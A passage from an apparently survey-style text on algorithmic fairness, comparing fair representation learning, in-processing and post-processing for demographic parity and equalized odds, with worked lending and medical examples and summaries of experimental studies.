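The limit applies to the sum of the two groups' error rates, regardless of the groups' sizes. If group 1 makes up 10% of applicants, a perfectly informed lender can select 30% of each group and be wrong about only 2% of all applicants. But all the mistakes are in group 1, where 20% of people get loans they won't repay. If the groups are the same size, the overall error rate is at least 10%.

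The limit is also often far below the errors that a model makes anyway. In Zhao and Gordon's version of the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than 50,000 dollars, so under parity the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 19.7%. Without any fairness step, their neural network had error rates summing to 27.5%, so a developer can't tell from the limit whether parity would make this model any worse. Adversarial training reduced the parity gap from 18.9 points to 3.2 and raised the sum of the error rates only to 29.5%.

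Finally, the limit counts errors against the recorded outcomes, which may be biased. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, give an example from hiring, where $Y$ records whether a human recruiter would consider a candidate qualified. Suppose 30% of each group is qualified, but recruiters recognise only a third of the qualified people in group 1. The recorded base rate is then 10% in group 1 and 30% in the other group. An employer who selects exactly the qualified candidates satisfies parity and makes no real mistakes, but has an error rate of 20% in group 1 when measured against the records. *Provably Fair Representations* notes that parity may suit such cases better than criteria that depend on past decisions.

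### The exact minimum

A model's features rarely determine the outcome, so even the best model makes mistakes. Let the Bayes-optimal score $r(x,a) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x, A=a)$ be the true probability of repayment given a person's features and group. Refusing a person with score $r$ is a mistake with probability $r$, and lending to them is a mistake with probability $1-r$. If refusing is coded as 0 and lending as 1, the probability of a mistake is the distance between $r$ and the decision. A group's expected error rate is therefore the average distance its scores move when the lender turns them into decisions.

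For a given selection rate $s$, the lender minimises this distance by selecting the people with the highest scores. Let $\nu_a$ be the distribution of $r$ in group $a$, and let $B_s$ be the distribution with a share $s$ at 1 and the rest at 0. The smallest possible error rate in the group is then the Wasserstein-1 distance between $\nu_a$ and $B_s$. Parity requires the same $s$ in both groups, so the smallest overall error rate is

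$$\min_{0 \le s \le 1}\ \sum_a p_a\, W_1(\nu_a, B_s),$$

where $p_a$ is group $a$'s share of the population. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, prove this for any number of groups, and in a more general form for outcomes with more than two values. It is a Wasserstein barycenter problem with the extra condition that the common distribution contains only zeros and ones.

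Among the 200 invented applicants, a quarter of group 0 and three quarters of group 1 score 0.8, and everyone else scores 0.2. Between selection rates of 25% and 75%, each additional loan in group 0 goes to someone with a score of 0.2, which raises the expected number of mistakes by 0.6. Each additional loan in group 1 goes to someone with a score of 0.8, which lowers it by 0.6. Under parity these changes cancel, so the error rate is 35% throughout this range, and it is higher outside it. No rule under parity is therefore more accurate than the lottery that gave loans to half of each group, which had an accuracy of 65%.

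The same calculation shows how much stricter fairness raises the minimum error rate. If the lender allows a parity gap of 10 points in this example, the minimum falls from 35% to 32%. At a gap of 50 points it reaches 20%, the error rate without any constraint.

Xian and colleagues also give two examples in which the difference in base rates poorly predicts how much parity reduces accuracy. In the first, everyone in one group has the positive outcome, and everyone in the other has a 50% chance of it. Selecting everybody satisfies parity and is as accurate as any other rule, so parity doesn't reduce accuracy even though the base rates differ by 50 percentage points. In the second, a third of each group has the positive outcome, but the features identify these people perfectly in one group and are uninformative in the other. Without parity, the most accurate rule selects a third of the first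 group and nobody in the second. Requiring parity therefore reduces accuracy even though the base rates are equal.

The next table compares the examples, assuming two groups of equal size:

| Example | Base rates | Lower limit from base rates | Minimum error without parity | Minimum error with parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly informed lender | 30% and 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 200 invented applicants | 35% and 65% | 15% | 20% | 35% |
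| One certain group, one at 50% | 100% and 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Features informative in one group only | 33% and 33% | 0% | 17% | 22% |

### Why a fair representation can't beat ideal post-processing

If a developer learns a representation $Z$ that is independent of the group $A$, and a lender makes decisions from $Z$ alone, those decisions satisfy parity. The developer computes $Z$ from people's features $X$, perhaps with $A$ and some random noise, so the whole process is one way of turning $X$ and $A$ into decisions. Its error rate can't be lower than the minimum over all such ways that satisfy parity. Xian and colleagues prove that post-processing the Bayes-optimal score reaches that minimum, so no fair representation can do better.

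The same reasoning applies to scores. Chzhen and colleagues proved that, when the optimal scores have no ties, rank matching them gives the lowest squared error possible under parity at every threshold. A score computed from a perfectly fair $Z$ therefore can't have a lower squared error.

A representation can match this result if, for example, the developer replaces each applicant's features with the rank of their Bayes-optimal score within their group. This rank, $Z$, is independent of the group and contains everything the lender needs for the best fair decision, but computing it is itself post-processing.

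Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024), in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, reach a similar conclusion by studying the representations themselves. They show that a developer can find the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy without training a representation, using only estimates of each person's outcome probabilities. People in the same group with the same probabilities can share a representation without worsening the trade-off. Each value of $Z$ needs to combine at most one kind of person from each group, much as rank matching pairs one score from each group. When perfect fairness is required, the calculation becomes a linear program closely related to optimal transport. On several benchmark datasets, their computed trade-off was better than that of Balunović and colleagues' normalizing flows, which suggests that the flows gave up more accuracy than necessary.

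*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) describes the ideal representation as one that keeps all the information about $Y$ and none about $A$, and points out that it generally can't exist when $Y$ and $A$ are related. Better training can't remove this conflict, because a $Z$ that determines $Y$ exactly must contain at least as much information about $A$ as $Y$ does. For two groups of equal size with base rates of 30% and 10%, that minimum is 0.032 nats.

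Learning a representation first can also give worse results than solving the problem directly. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*, call this loss the cost of mistrust, because the extra step is useful when the data user can't be trusted with the protected attribute. An earlier version of their work, *Provably Fair Representations*, measures the loss with a combined penalty for errors and unfairness. The loss is zero exactly when the best decision is the same for everyone who shares a representation. Suppose a representation merges two kinds of loan applicants. Nothing is lost if the best rule would lend to both, but if it would lend to only one kind, the lender can no longer apply it.

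### Where the argument stops

The argument compares a representation with post-processing of the true probabilities, which nobody knows. If a developer post-processes an estimated score, parity still holds however bad the estimates are, but accuracy falls. Xian and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the error rate exceeds the minimum by at most twice the average error in the estimated probabilities. If the estimates are off by 3 percentage points on average, the error rate is at most 6 points above the minimum.

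If the score is calibrated in each group, post-processing gives the most accurate fair decisions that anyone could make from that score and the group. But a calibrated score may still have discarded useful information. For example, a model that gives everyone their group's base rate is perfectly calibrated, yet a lender who uses it can only choose at random within each group. A fair representation learned from the original features could easily lead to more accurate decisions.

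Limits on the kind of model can cause the same problem. Woodworth and Gunasekar (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, prove that post-processing for equalized odds can then be far from optimal. To see why, suppose two groups are the same size, half of each group repays, and a model may use only one of two features:

- The first predicts repayment perfectly in group 0 but is no better than a coin flip in group 1, so its accuracy is 75%.
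- The second is right about 74% of repayers and 74% of defaulters in both groups.

Ordinary training picks the first feature. Because that feature is useless in group 1, post-processing for equalized odds must ignore it in group 0 too, and accuracy drops to 50%. A developer who required equalized odds during training would pick the second feature and get 74% accuracy.

A similar failure is possible under demographic parity. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other repay, a model that predicts repayment from group membership alone is 80% accurate, but its scores are useless for choosing people within a group.

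Woodworth and Gunasekar conclude that developers need to include fairness in training. But they argue that the exact training problem is computationally intractable, so they suggest a weaker version of equalized odds that is easier to impose.

The ideal post-processing rule also needs to know each applicant's group. Post-processing is still possible without it, because attribute-blind methods such as the bias scores of Chen, Klochkov and Liu can estimate group membership from the features. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) therefore go too far in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* when they rule out post-processing because they assume $A$ is available only during training. But Divol and Gaucher prove that, with two groups and under mild conditions, the best attribute-blind fair score depends on the probability of belonging to each group as well as the probability of repayment.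 An attribute-blind representation still can't beat the best attribute-blind rule, but reaching that rule requires a second model to predict the group.

The last problem is small samples. As with rank matching, the developer has to estimate each group's score distribution, and the smallest group limits how precise the result can be. Xian and colleagues show that estimation errors can reduce accuracy as well as widen the parity gap. Their proof requires a sample that the developer didn't use to train the score, which leaves less data for training. In their experiments, gaps remained on tasks with many groups and outcomes, and they suspect that too little data was the main reason. With few people, a method that trains the model and its fairness correction together might do better or worse than post-processing, and the theory doesn't establish which.

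### Does fairness at every threshold cost more than fairness at one?

Requiring demographic parity at every threshold loses no more accuracy than requiring it at a single threshold, if the lender knows each applicant's group and only makes yes-or-no decisions. At any selection rate, the best rule that satisfies parity selects the same top share of each group. If there are no ties, rank matching does this at every threshold, so its decisions are the best that parity allows.

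In the earlier example, two groups of equal size have calibrated scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in group 0, and 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in group 1. A lender who wants parity only when selecting half of each group can use a threshold of 0.5 for group 0 and 0.7 for group 1. Rank matching instead gives both groups scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a shared threshold of 0.6 selects the same people. Both methods have an expected error rate of 30%, compared with 27.5% for the best rule without parity.

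Ties don't change this conclusion if the developer breaks them at random. People in the same group with the same score are equally good choices judging by their scores, so which of them get loans doesn't affect expected accuracy. The argument also doesn't require perfect scores, because separate thresholds and rank matching use the same order within each group, and errors in that order affect both equally. Errors in the probabilities may still lead the lender to choose the wrong selection rate.

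The extra cost of threshold invariance falls on the scores themselves. A lender who uses separate thresholds can leave the scores alone, while rank matching has to change them. Suppose people at a given rank have scores that differ by $\Delta$ between the two groups. Moving both to the weighted average adds $p_0 p_1 \Delta^2$ to the mean squared error at that rank. Averaged over ranks, the increase is

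$$p_0\, p_1\, W_2^2(\nu_0, \nu_1),$$

where $W_2^2$ is the average of $\Delta^2$. In the example, $\Delta$ is always 0.2, so the mean squared error rises from 0.18 to $0.18 + 0.25 \times 0.04 = 0.19$.

The difference in base rates sets a minimum for this increase. The average of $\Delta^2$ is at least the square of the average $\Delta$, and for calibrated scores the average $\Delta$ equals the difference in base rates. The increase is therefore at least $p_0 p_1 (\pi_0 - \pi_1)^2$, or 0.01 for two equal groups with base rates of 30% and 10%.

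The new scores also lose calibration by group. Among people with a new score of 0.7, 60% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 repay. The average is still 70%, so the score is correct for applicants as a whole but not for either group. This matters to a lender who uses the scores to set interest rates, but not to one who only compares them with a threshold.

A developer can reduce the cost by accepting a small gap. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, limit the distance between the groups' score distributions instead of requiring it to be zero. The best way to minimise squared error depends on how the developer measures the distance:

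- A limit on the average distance, which equals the average parity gap over thresholds, reduces the difference between the groups by the same amount at every rank, and to zero where it was smaller than that.
- A limit on the average squared distance reduces all differences by the same proportion.
- A limit on the largest distance changes only the differences that exceed it.

### Why the argument doesn't carry over to equalized odds

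Zhao, Coston and colleagues point out that the lower limit on error from base rates disappears under equalized odds, because a perfect predictor satisfies this criterion. But the argument that threshold invariance adds no loss of accuracy doesn't apply to equalized odds, because selecting the same top share of each group generally gives the groups different error rates. In the example above, selecting the top half of each group gives loans to 70% of repayers in group 0 and 64% in group 1. Among defaulters, 30% in group 0 and 17% in group 1 get loans.

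Hardt and colleagues' lottery can match these rates at one threshold. But running a separate lottery for each threshold doesn't produce a single score, because an applicant could be accepted at a strict threshold and rejected at a lenient one.

That doesn't prove that threshold invariance must reduce accuracy further. If the developer knows both groups' ROC curves exactly and may use random numbers, a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell implies that threshold invariance can be achieved with no further loss of expected accuracy. According to the theorem, if one score's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, the developer can give the first score exactly the second's curve by adding suitable randomness. Here, the developer randomises each group's scores to match the lower of the two groups' curves at each false positive rate. This gives one score that satisfies equalized odds at every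 threshold.

In the example of the 200 applicants, the lottery for equalized odds selected 68% of repayers and 32% of defaulters in each group. If the developer runs the lottery once and gives a score of 1 to everyone it selects and 0 to everyone else, the score satisfies equalized odds at every threshold. Its expected accuracy is still 68%, but chance permanently determines some people's scores.

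### Scores that don't use group membership

Attribute-blind scores can lose more accuracy when they have to be fair at every threshold. Divol and Gaucher identify the condition that determines whether this happens, which they call nestedness. It holds if anyone refused a loan by the best fair rule at one threshold is also refused by the best fair rule at any stricter threshold. Then a single score gives the best fair decision at every threshold. If nestedness fails, thresholding the fair score with the lowest squared error gives a worse decision than the best fair rule for at least one weighting of the two types of error.

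The condition can fail because some people's features reveal more about their group than others' do. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants, 50 from each group, and sees only which of four types each belongs to:

| Type | Applicants | From group 0 | From group 1 | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 6 | 14 | 90% |
| B | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| C | 20 | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| D | 20 | 6 | 14 | 5% |

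The lender wants to lend to type A, which contains eight more people from group 1 than from group 0. It can restore parity by adding type B or type C, since each contains eight more people from group 0 than from group 1. Suppose a loan is worth the probability of repayment minus the break-even probability.

If the break-even probability is 40%, type B is worth $40 \times 0.2 = 8$ and type C is worth $20 \times 0.3 = 6$. The best fair rule therefore selects A and B, which gives loans to 30 people from each group. If the break-even probability rises to 55%, B is worth only 2 and C is worth 3. The best rule now selects A and C, or 20 people from each group, so the stricter policy accepts type C applicants whom the more lenient one refused.

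No single score can produce both decisions, because raising a threshold can only remove people. If the score gives the best result at 55%, the lender earns at most 17 at 40%, instead of 18. If it gives the best result at 40%, the lender earns at most 9 at 55%, instead of 10.

Besides reducing accuracy, parity can reverse the order of applicants. Under the lenient policy in the example, the lender accepts type B and refuses type C, although C is more likely to repay and both types include people from both groups. Divol and Gaucher prove that if the original score violates parity and the features never reveal anyone's group with certainty, every attribute-blind score that satisfies parity changes the order of some people within the same group. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (2020) constructs attribute-blind scores that satisfy parity, including one with equal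 average errors in both groups, but concludes that none of them fits an intuitive idea of fairness, which it attributes to the ban on using group membership.

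## Which route keeps more accuracy in experiments?

In theory, no route to demographic parity beats post-processing a perfect score, but real scores are imperfect, so the routes have to be compared in experiments. In the largest comparison, post-processing one accurate model did at least as well as every alternative, including the 2013 representation method. However, it used only tabular data and tested decisions rather than whole scores. Results on images are more mixed, and very few experiments compare the routes across all thresholds.

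### Undoing a fairness method to compare the scores underneath

Many researchers expect in-processing to give the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because it optimises both during training. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats this view. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue that earlier experiments often put post-processing at a disadvantage in two ways. First, the methods started from models of different quality, so one could score higher just because its underlying model was better. Second, researchers usually made post-processing equalise error rates exactly but let competing methods leave a gap between groups, which made it easier for those methods to reach higher accuracy.

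They address the first problem with a method called unprocessing, which takes a model trained to be fair and gives each group whichever threshold makes its decisions most accurate, ignoring fairness. In the earlier example with rank-matched scores, both groups have scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a shared threshold of 0.6 gives an error rate of 30%. If the lender keeps 0.6 for group 0 but lowers the threshold to 0.4 for group 1, the error rate falls to 27.5%, the same as for the best rule without parity, so changing the thresholds restores all the lost accuracy.

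Unprocessing makes it possible to rank two models when one is more accurate and the other is fairer. Suppose model A is 82% accurate with a gap of 30 points in error rates, and model B, trained with a fairness penalty, is 78% accurate with a gap of 5 points. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy only to 80%, A has the better scores. Cruz and Hardt would then expect A to be more accurate than B after post-processing reduces A's gap to 5 points.

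A linear program can find the most accurate group thresholds for any permitted gap $r$ in true and false positive rates. Allowing a small gap can remove the need for random decisions. In one example, exact equality required them, but a permitted gap of 5 points did not.

They tested four ordinary types of model: gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They combined these with five fairness methods: the 2013 method of Zemel and colleagues, a method that removes correlations between the features and the group, and three in-processing methods. This gave 20 variants, including the ordinary models on their own. They trained each variant with 50 randomly chosen settings, for a total of 1,000 models per test.

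Cruz and Hardt ran 11 tests with 1,000 models each. Ten tests used five US census datasets of 0.6 to 2.3 million people, each used once with four racial groups and once with two. The last test used a health survey of about 49,000 people. In each test, they unprocessed all the models on validation data, picked the most accurate one, and post-processed it to a range of permitted gaps. On new data, this model matched or beat the accuracy of all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

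The 2013 method reached small gaps but lost a lot of accuracy, and none of its models came close to the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. The study tested no other learned representation, so the result doesn't cover adversarial encoders, normalizing flows or FARE.

In three of the five census tests with four groups, the model with the best scores had been trained with a fairness method, so the study doesn't show that fairness training is useless. Cruz and Hardt unprocessed that model and then post-processed it like any other. They suggest that some fairness methods may produce better scores because those methods use much more computing time. One in-processing method took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting, whereas finding the group thresholds usually took a few seconds.

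Some of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the methods. With only two racial groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 10 points before any post-processing on four of the five census datasets, and below 1 point on two of them.

Cruz and Hardt measured fairness only by equalized odds for yes-or-no decisions, and used no measure that covers all thresholds, such as the average gap. They left images and text to future work. They think gradient boosting comes close to the best possible score on tabular data, which would explain why the failures that Woodworth and Gunasekar constructed didn't appear.

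### One rule, three stages

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, start from the most accurate rule for a given gap in selection rates. If the rule can use group membership, it lends when the probability of repayment is above

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{t}{2p_0} \text{ in group 0} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t}{2p_1} \text{ in group 1},$$

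where $p_a$ is the group's share of the population. Here $t$ sets the strength of the correction and is not itself a threshold. With two equally large groups and $t = 0.1$, the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6.

The same rule can be pursued at each of the three stages:

- Post-processing applies the two thresholds to the scores of a finished model.
- In-processing changes the price of mistakes. In group 1, training counts a loan to a defaulter as 0.6 of a mistake and the refusal of a repayer as 0.4.
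- Pre-processing resamples the training data so that group 1 contains more defaulters and fewer repayers, in proportion to the same two weights.

On simulated data, where logistic regression can represent the best rule, the stage made no difference to accuracy. All three methods were 72.2% accurate when aiming for exact parity, compared with a theoretical maximum of 72.7%.

Zeng and colleagues then ran experiments on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of law school applicants. They used the same small neural network for every method and repeated each experiment 50 times. Their three methods again produced gaps close to their targets. When the target was zero, the post-processed decisions had an average gap of 0.6 points on Adult and 3 points on the much smaller COMPAS data.

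Zeng and colleagues also tested six existing methods. Adversarial training had a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the other two in-processing methods and didn't get near exact parity, which they attribute to unstable training. However, their adversary was linear and received only the classifier's output, so this result is weak evidence about adversaries that take the whole representation $Z$ as input, as in the method of Madras and colleagues. The three post-processing methods, including those of Xian and colleagues and of Chen, Klochkov and Liu, performed about equally well, as expected, since they estimate the same rule.

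Xian and colleagues compare their method only with another post-processing method, FairProjection, so their experiments don't help to choose between the routes. The experiments include text data, for which the language model BERT turned short biographies into lists of numbers and a logistic regression predicted each person's occupation from those numbers. Their method achieved smaller gaps than FairProjection and a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness, especially with many possible occupations.

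### Results that favour fairness during training

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports 83.3% accuracy on the Adult dataset for its in-processing method, a fairness penalty, and 80.3% for a post-processing method. The gaps in error rates were similar, at 2.3 points for the penalty and 2.1 for post-processing. The gap in selection rates was smaller with the penalty, at 2.4 points against 5.8.

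This may be an example of the first problem that Cruz and Hardt describe. The penalised model had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for the post-processed model, so it may simply have had better underlying scores. Testing this would require unprocessing the penalised model and then applying group thresholds to the same scores.

A simulation gives a different reason to prefer in-processing. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) adds bias to training data, then measures how often a corrected model agrees with the best possible classifier. In-processing and post-processing for equalized odds gave similar results in its main case study. In further tests with different base rates, agreement for the minority group tended to be lower after post-processing than after in-processing. Overall accuracy could hide this difference because the minority group contributes little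 to it.

### Methods that belong to both routes

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, turn in-processing methods into post-processing ones. They keep a finished model $f_{\text{base}}$ and train a small correction $T$ that reads the person's features:

$$f_{\text{fair}}(x) = f_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x).$$

Training keeps the new outputs close to the old ones while reducing the same fairness penalty $\Omega$ that an in-processing method would use. For some models this leads to exactly the same result. Take linear regression, and let $f_{\text{base}}$ be the ordinary least-squares fit. For any other linear model $f$ with the same features,

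$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - f(x_i))^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - f_{\text{base}}(x_i))^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f(x_i) - f_{\text{base}}(x_i))^2.$$

The cross term vanishes because the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the features. The first term on the right doesn't depend on $f$, so minimising prediction error plus $\lambda\,\Omega$ is the same as minimising the distance from the base model plus $\lambda\,\Omega$. Ţifrea and colleagues prove a similar identity for logistic regression and related models.

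There is no such proof for neural networks, but in experiments on five tabular datasets the converted methods had about the same trade-offs as the originals. They did better when group membership was known for few people. The correction doesn't need a new person's group, but unlike rank matching, it needs the person's features as well as the score.

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, instead train a representation to suit later post-processing. A company may want to tighten or relax its fairness limit after deployment. Group thresholds make this easy, but depending on how the scores are distributed, relaxing the limit slightly may regain little accuracy.

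If exact parity requires a threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.5 for group 1 in the earlier example, the company must refuse everyone in that group whose probability of repayment is between 0.5 and 0.6. When the company relaxes the limit, the threshold moves down from 0.6, and the applicants just below it get loans first. Lending to someone with a probability of 0.59 raises the expected number of correct decisions by $2 \times 0.59 - 1 = 0.18$, while lending to someone with a probability of 0.51 raises it by only 0.02. A small relaxation therefore regains more accuracy if many of the applicants between 0.5 and 0.6 are close to 0.6.

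The algorithm has three parts:

1. An encoder for each group transforms the features into $Z$, and a predictor turns $Z$ into a score. For any given encoder, training chooses the predictor with the lowest prediction loss.
2. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{dist}} + \lambda L_{\text{pred}}$. $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction loss. $L_{\text{dist}}$ is the average distance to the exact-parity threshold, counting only people whose scores lie between that threshold and the ordinary one.
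3. After training, a quick search finds the group thresholds for any chosen gap in selection rates.

The exact-parity threshold depends on everyone's scores, so it moves whenever the encoder changes. Sakata and Fukuchi calculate how the threshold moves by replacing the yes-or-no decisions with a smooth approximation.

The experiments used two sets of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace, and the Adult and COMPAS datasets. The next table shows how much of the area between a poor reference point and the ideal corner (high accuracy, no gap) each method's results cover, averaged over five runs. Higher is better.

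| Method | CelebA | UTKFace | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-processing, EPO | 0.773 | 0.846 | 0.724 | 0.819 |
| In-processing, FairBiNN | 0.692 | 0.888 | 0.755 | 0.841 |
| Ordinary post-processing | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.785 | 0.760 |
| Sakata and Fukuchi | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.801 | 0.816 |

The new method beat ordinary post-processing on all four datasets, though on Adult the difference of 0.016 was smaller than the standard deviation between runs (about 0.04). At least one in-processing method beat ordinary post-processing on both image datasets and on COMPAS. This is some evidence that Cruz and Hardt's conclusion doesn't extend to images.

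A second measure, which penalises poor results at any setting, reverses that ranking. By this measure, the new method came first and ordinary post-processing second on every dataset. The in-processing methods have to retrain the model for each level of fairness, and some of those runs gave poor results.

Sakata and Fukuchi learn a representation $Z$, but their training doesn't hide group membership. $Z$ is therefore not a fair representation in this field's sense, and anyone else who uses it gets no fairness guarantee. The fairness comes entirely from the group thresholds, and the representation only reduces the accuracy lost by applying them. The method handles only two groups and binary outcomes, and it controls the gap in the final decisions, not in the scores.

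Combining the routes doesn't always help. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models with an in-processing method until the gap fell below a set limit, then post-processed them. On census data and Brazilian exam data, the results generally lay between those of the two methods used alone. Combining may have helped less here because both steps had the same goal, whereas Sakata and Fukuchi trained the scores specifically for the thresholds applied afterward.

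### Comparisons across all thresholds

All the comparisons so far measured the fairness of decisions. Jiang and colleagues instead tested whole scores, comparing their Wasserstein penalty with rank matching, both applied to logistic regression. In the table below, the gap is averaged over all thresholds and summed over all pairs of groups. The first error column shows the error when everyone gets the more common decision.

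| Dataset | Error, same decision for all | Error, no fairness step | Error, penalty | Error, post-processing | Average gap, penalty | Average gap, post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | about 24% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 17.4% | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| German Credit | about 30% | 24.8% | 30.6% | 25.8% | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Bank marketing | about 11% | 9.4% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 0.050 | 0.062 |
| Crime | about 30% | 11.6% | 31.3% | 32.1% | 0.039 | 0.680 |

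The Adult dataset gives the clearest comparison, because the two methods left almost the same average gap. At a threshold of 0.5, the error rate there was 2.5 percentage points lower with post-processing than with fair representation learning.

On the other three datasets, the penalised model was no more accurate than giving everyone the same decision, and its gap at a threshold of 0.5 was almost exactly zero. It probably gave nearly everyone the same decision at that threshold. One reason is that Jiang and colleagues chose the settings with the smallest average gap, regardless of accuracy. A weaker penalty might have compared better.

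On the crime data, post-processing was just as inaccurate and also left a much larger gap, which averaged about 2.4 points across the 28 pairs of groups. The method had to estimate score distributions for eight groups from only 1,495 communities.

Jiang and colleagues also report the error averaged over all thresholds, which was slightly lower for the penalty on Adult (20.8% against 21.4%). This average is a poor guide, and AUROC would have been a better choice. A random threshold misclassifies a repayer with probability $1-R$ and a defaulter with probability $R$, so the average error is the mean of $|y - R|$, the measure from the 2013 paper under which constant scores can beat informative ones.

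Two studies from 2026 cover many thresholds but don't compare in-processing with post-processing. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) plots AUROC against a Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure of disparity, which is based on the largest gap over all thresholds. Two in-processing methods tended to have better trade-offs than the paper's own pre-processing method. The paper describes this result as expected, because in-processing can adjust the final model directly, while pre-processing has to work for any model. *CAFP* (2026) tests a post-processing method at 25 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. On the Adult dataset, the method reduced the gap in selection rates throughout that range with almost no loss of accuracy, but the study compares the method only with the original model and another post-processing method.

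For demographic parity, some of the single-threshold evidence also applies to threshold-invariant scores, because rank matching selects the same people as separate group thresholds at the same selection rate. A test of group thresholds therefore also measures how accurate a threshold-invariant score would be at that rate. This inference doesn't hold for in-processing or for equalized odds, so Cruz and Hardt's result can't establish which route gives the best score for every threshold.

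### Why the studies disagree

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) is a benchmark built around differences in the problems that fairness methods solve, including the type of output they aim to produce. It includes the methods of Zemel and colleagues and of Madras and colleagues, which aim at continuous scores, and Cruz and Hardt's post-processing, which aims at yes-or-no decisions. Post-processing is therefore suited to a test of decisions at one threshold, and the other two to a test of scores. Even the benchmark's test of scores compares only group means, not whole distributions.

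Access to the protected attribute also affects accuracy. Group thresholds require it for every new applicant, while many in-processing methods require it only in training. On Adult, Jiang and colleagues' penalty had an error of 19.9% in the version that takes race and sex as inputs and 23.0% in the version that doesn't, although the 23.0% version also left a smaller gap. Comparing an attribute-aware method with an attribute-blind one therefore partly measures the value of that information.

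The disparity between groups can depend on how many groups are compared. On the census income data, the most accurate model in Cruz and Hardt's study had a gap in error rates of 38 points with four racial groups and 16 points with two. Defrance and colleagues therefore measure disparity separately for two groups, for combinations such as Black women, and for each attribute on its own.

Tuning affects the result too. Cruz and Hardt tried 50 random settings for every variant, but researchers who propose a new method have a reason to tune it more carefully than its competitors. Small datasets also make it hard to tell a real improvement from luck. In Sakata and Fukuchi's results on COMPAS, the figure for ordinary post-processing had a standard deviation of 0.084 between runs, larger than the gap between that figure and either in-processing method's. Cruz and Hardt left out German Credit, and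 they left out COMPAS because of errors in how its data were collected.

Nearly all these studies measure accuracy against recorded outcomes that may be biased. Defrance and colleagues include a dataset of 856 school pupils that has both people's predictions of how the pupils would do and their actual results. Researchers can train a model on the predictions, which stand in for biased records, and test it against the actual results to see whether an apparent loss of accuracy is real.

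## What else is lost when groups get identical scores?

If base rates differ, giving two groups identical score distributions reduces accuracy and makes the same score correspond to a different risk in each group. Error rates also usually differ between groups for people with the same outcome. These effects follow from requiring identical distributions, so they occur with both learned representations and post-processing. Accepting them is easiest to justify when the recorded outcomes reflect past discrimination.

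### What each kind of invariance rules out

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compare two goals for a representation. Marginal invariance, $Z \perp A$, gives demographic parity at every threshold, and class-conditional invariance, $Z \perp A \mid Y$, gives equalized odds at every threshold. When base rates differ, each goal conflicts with the other two fairness criteria:

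| Goal | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal invariance | Yes | Only if the score is useless | Never |
| Class-conditional invariance | Only if the score is useless | Yes | Only if prediction is perfect |

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a short proof that a score can't be calibrated in two groups with different base rates if its distribution is the same in both. If a score is calibrated in a group, its average there equals the group's base rate, but two groups with identical score distributions have the same average score.

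Class-conditional invariance conflicts with calibration for a different reason. Suppose a test result is four times as common among ill people as among healthy people, in both groups. The result then multiplies the odds of illness by four. If 20% of one group and 40% of the other are ill, the result raises the risk to 50% in the first group and 73% in the second. A score based on this result can't match both risks unless it also uses group membership.

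### One score, two risks

Suppose a hospital scores 100 women and 100 men for a disease that 20 of the women and 40 of the men have. Its scores have the same distribution in both groups:

| Score | Women | Ill women | Men | Ill men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40 | 16 (40%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| 0.1 | 60 | 4 (7%) | 60 | 8 (13%) |

The scores are correct for patients as a whole, since 48 of the 80 people who score 0.6 are ill. But a score of 0.6 means a 40% risk for a woman and an 80% risk for a man. If treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 50%, a doctor who relies on the score treats 40 women whose risk is too low. If it is worthwhile only above 70%, the doctor fails to treat 40 men whose risk is high enough.

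The example also violates equalized odds. At a threshold of 0.5, the doctor treats 80% of ill people in each group, but treats 30% of healthy women and 13% of healthy men.

The average score is 0.3 in both groups, which is 10 percentage points too high for women and 10 points too low for men. The difference between these errors, 20 points, equals the difference in base rates. This is always true when $R \perp A$, because the average scores cancel:

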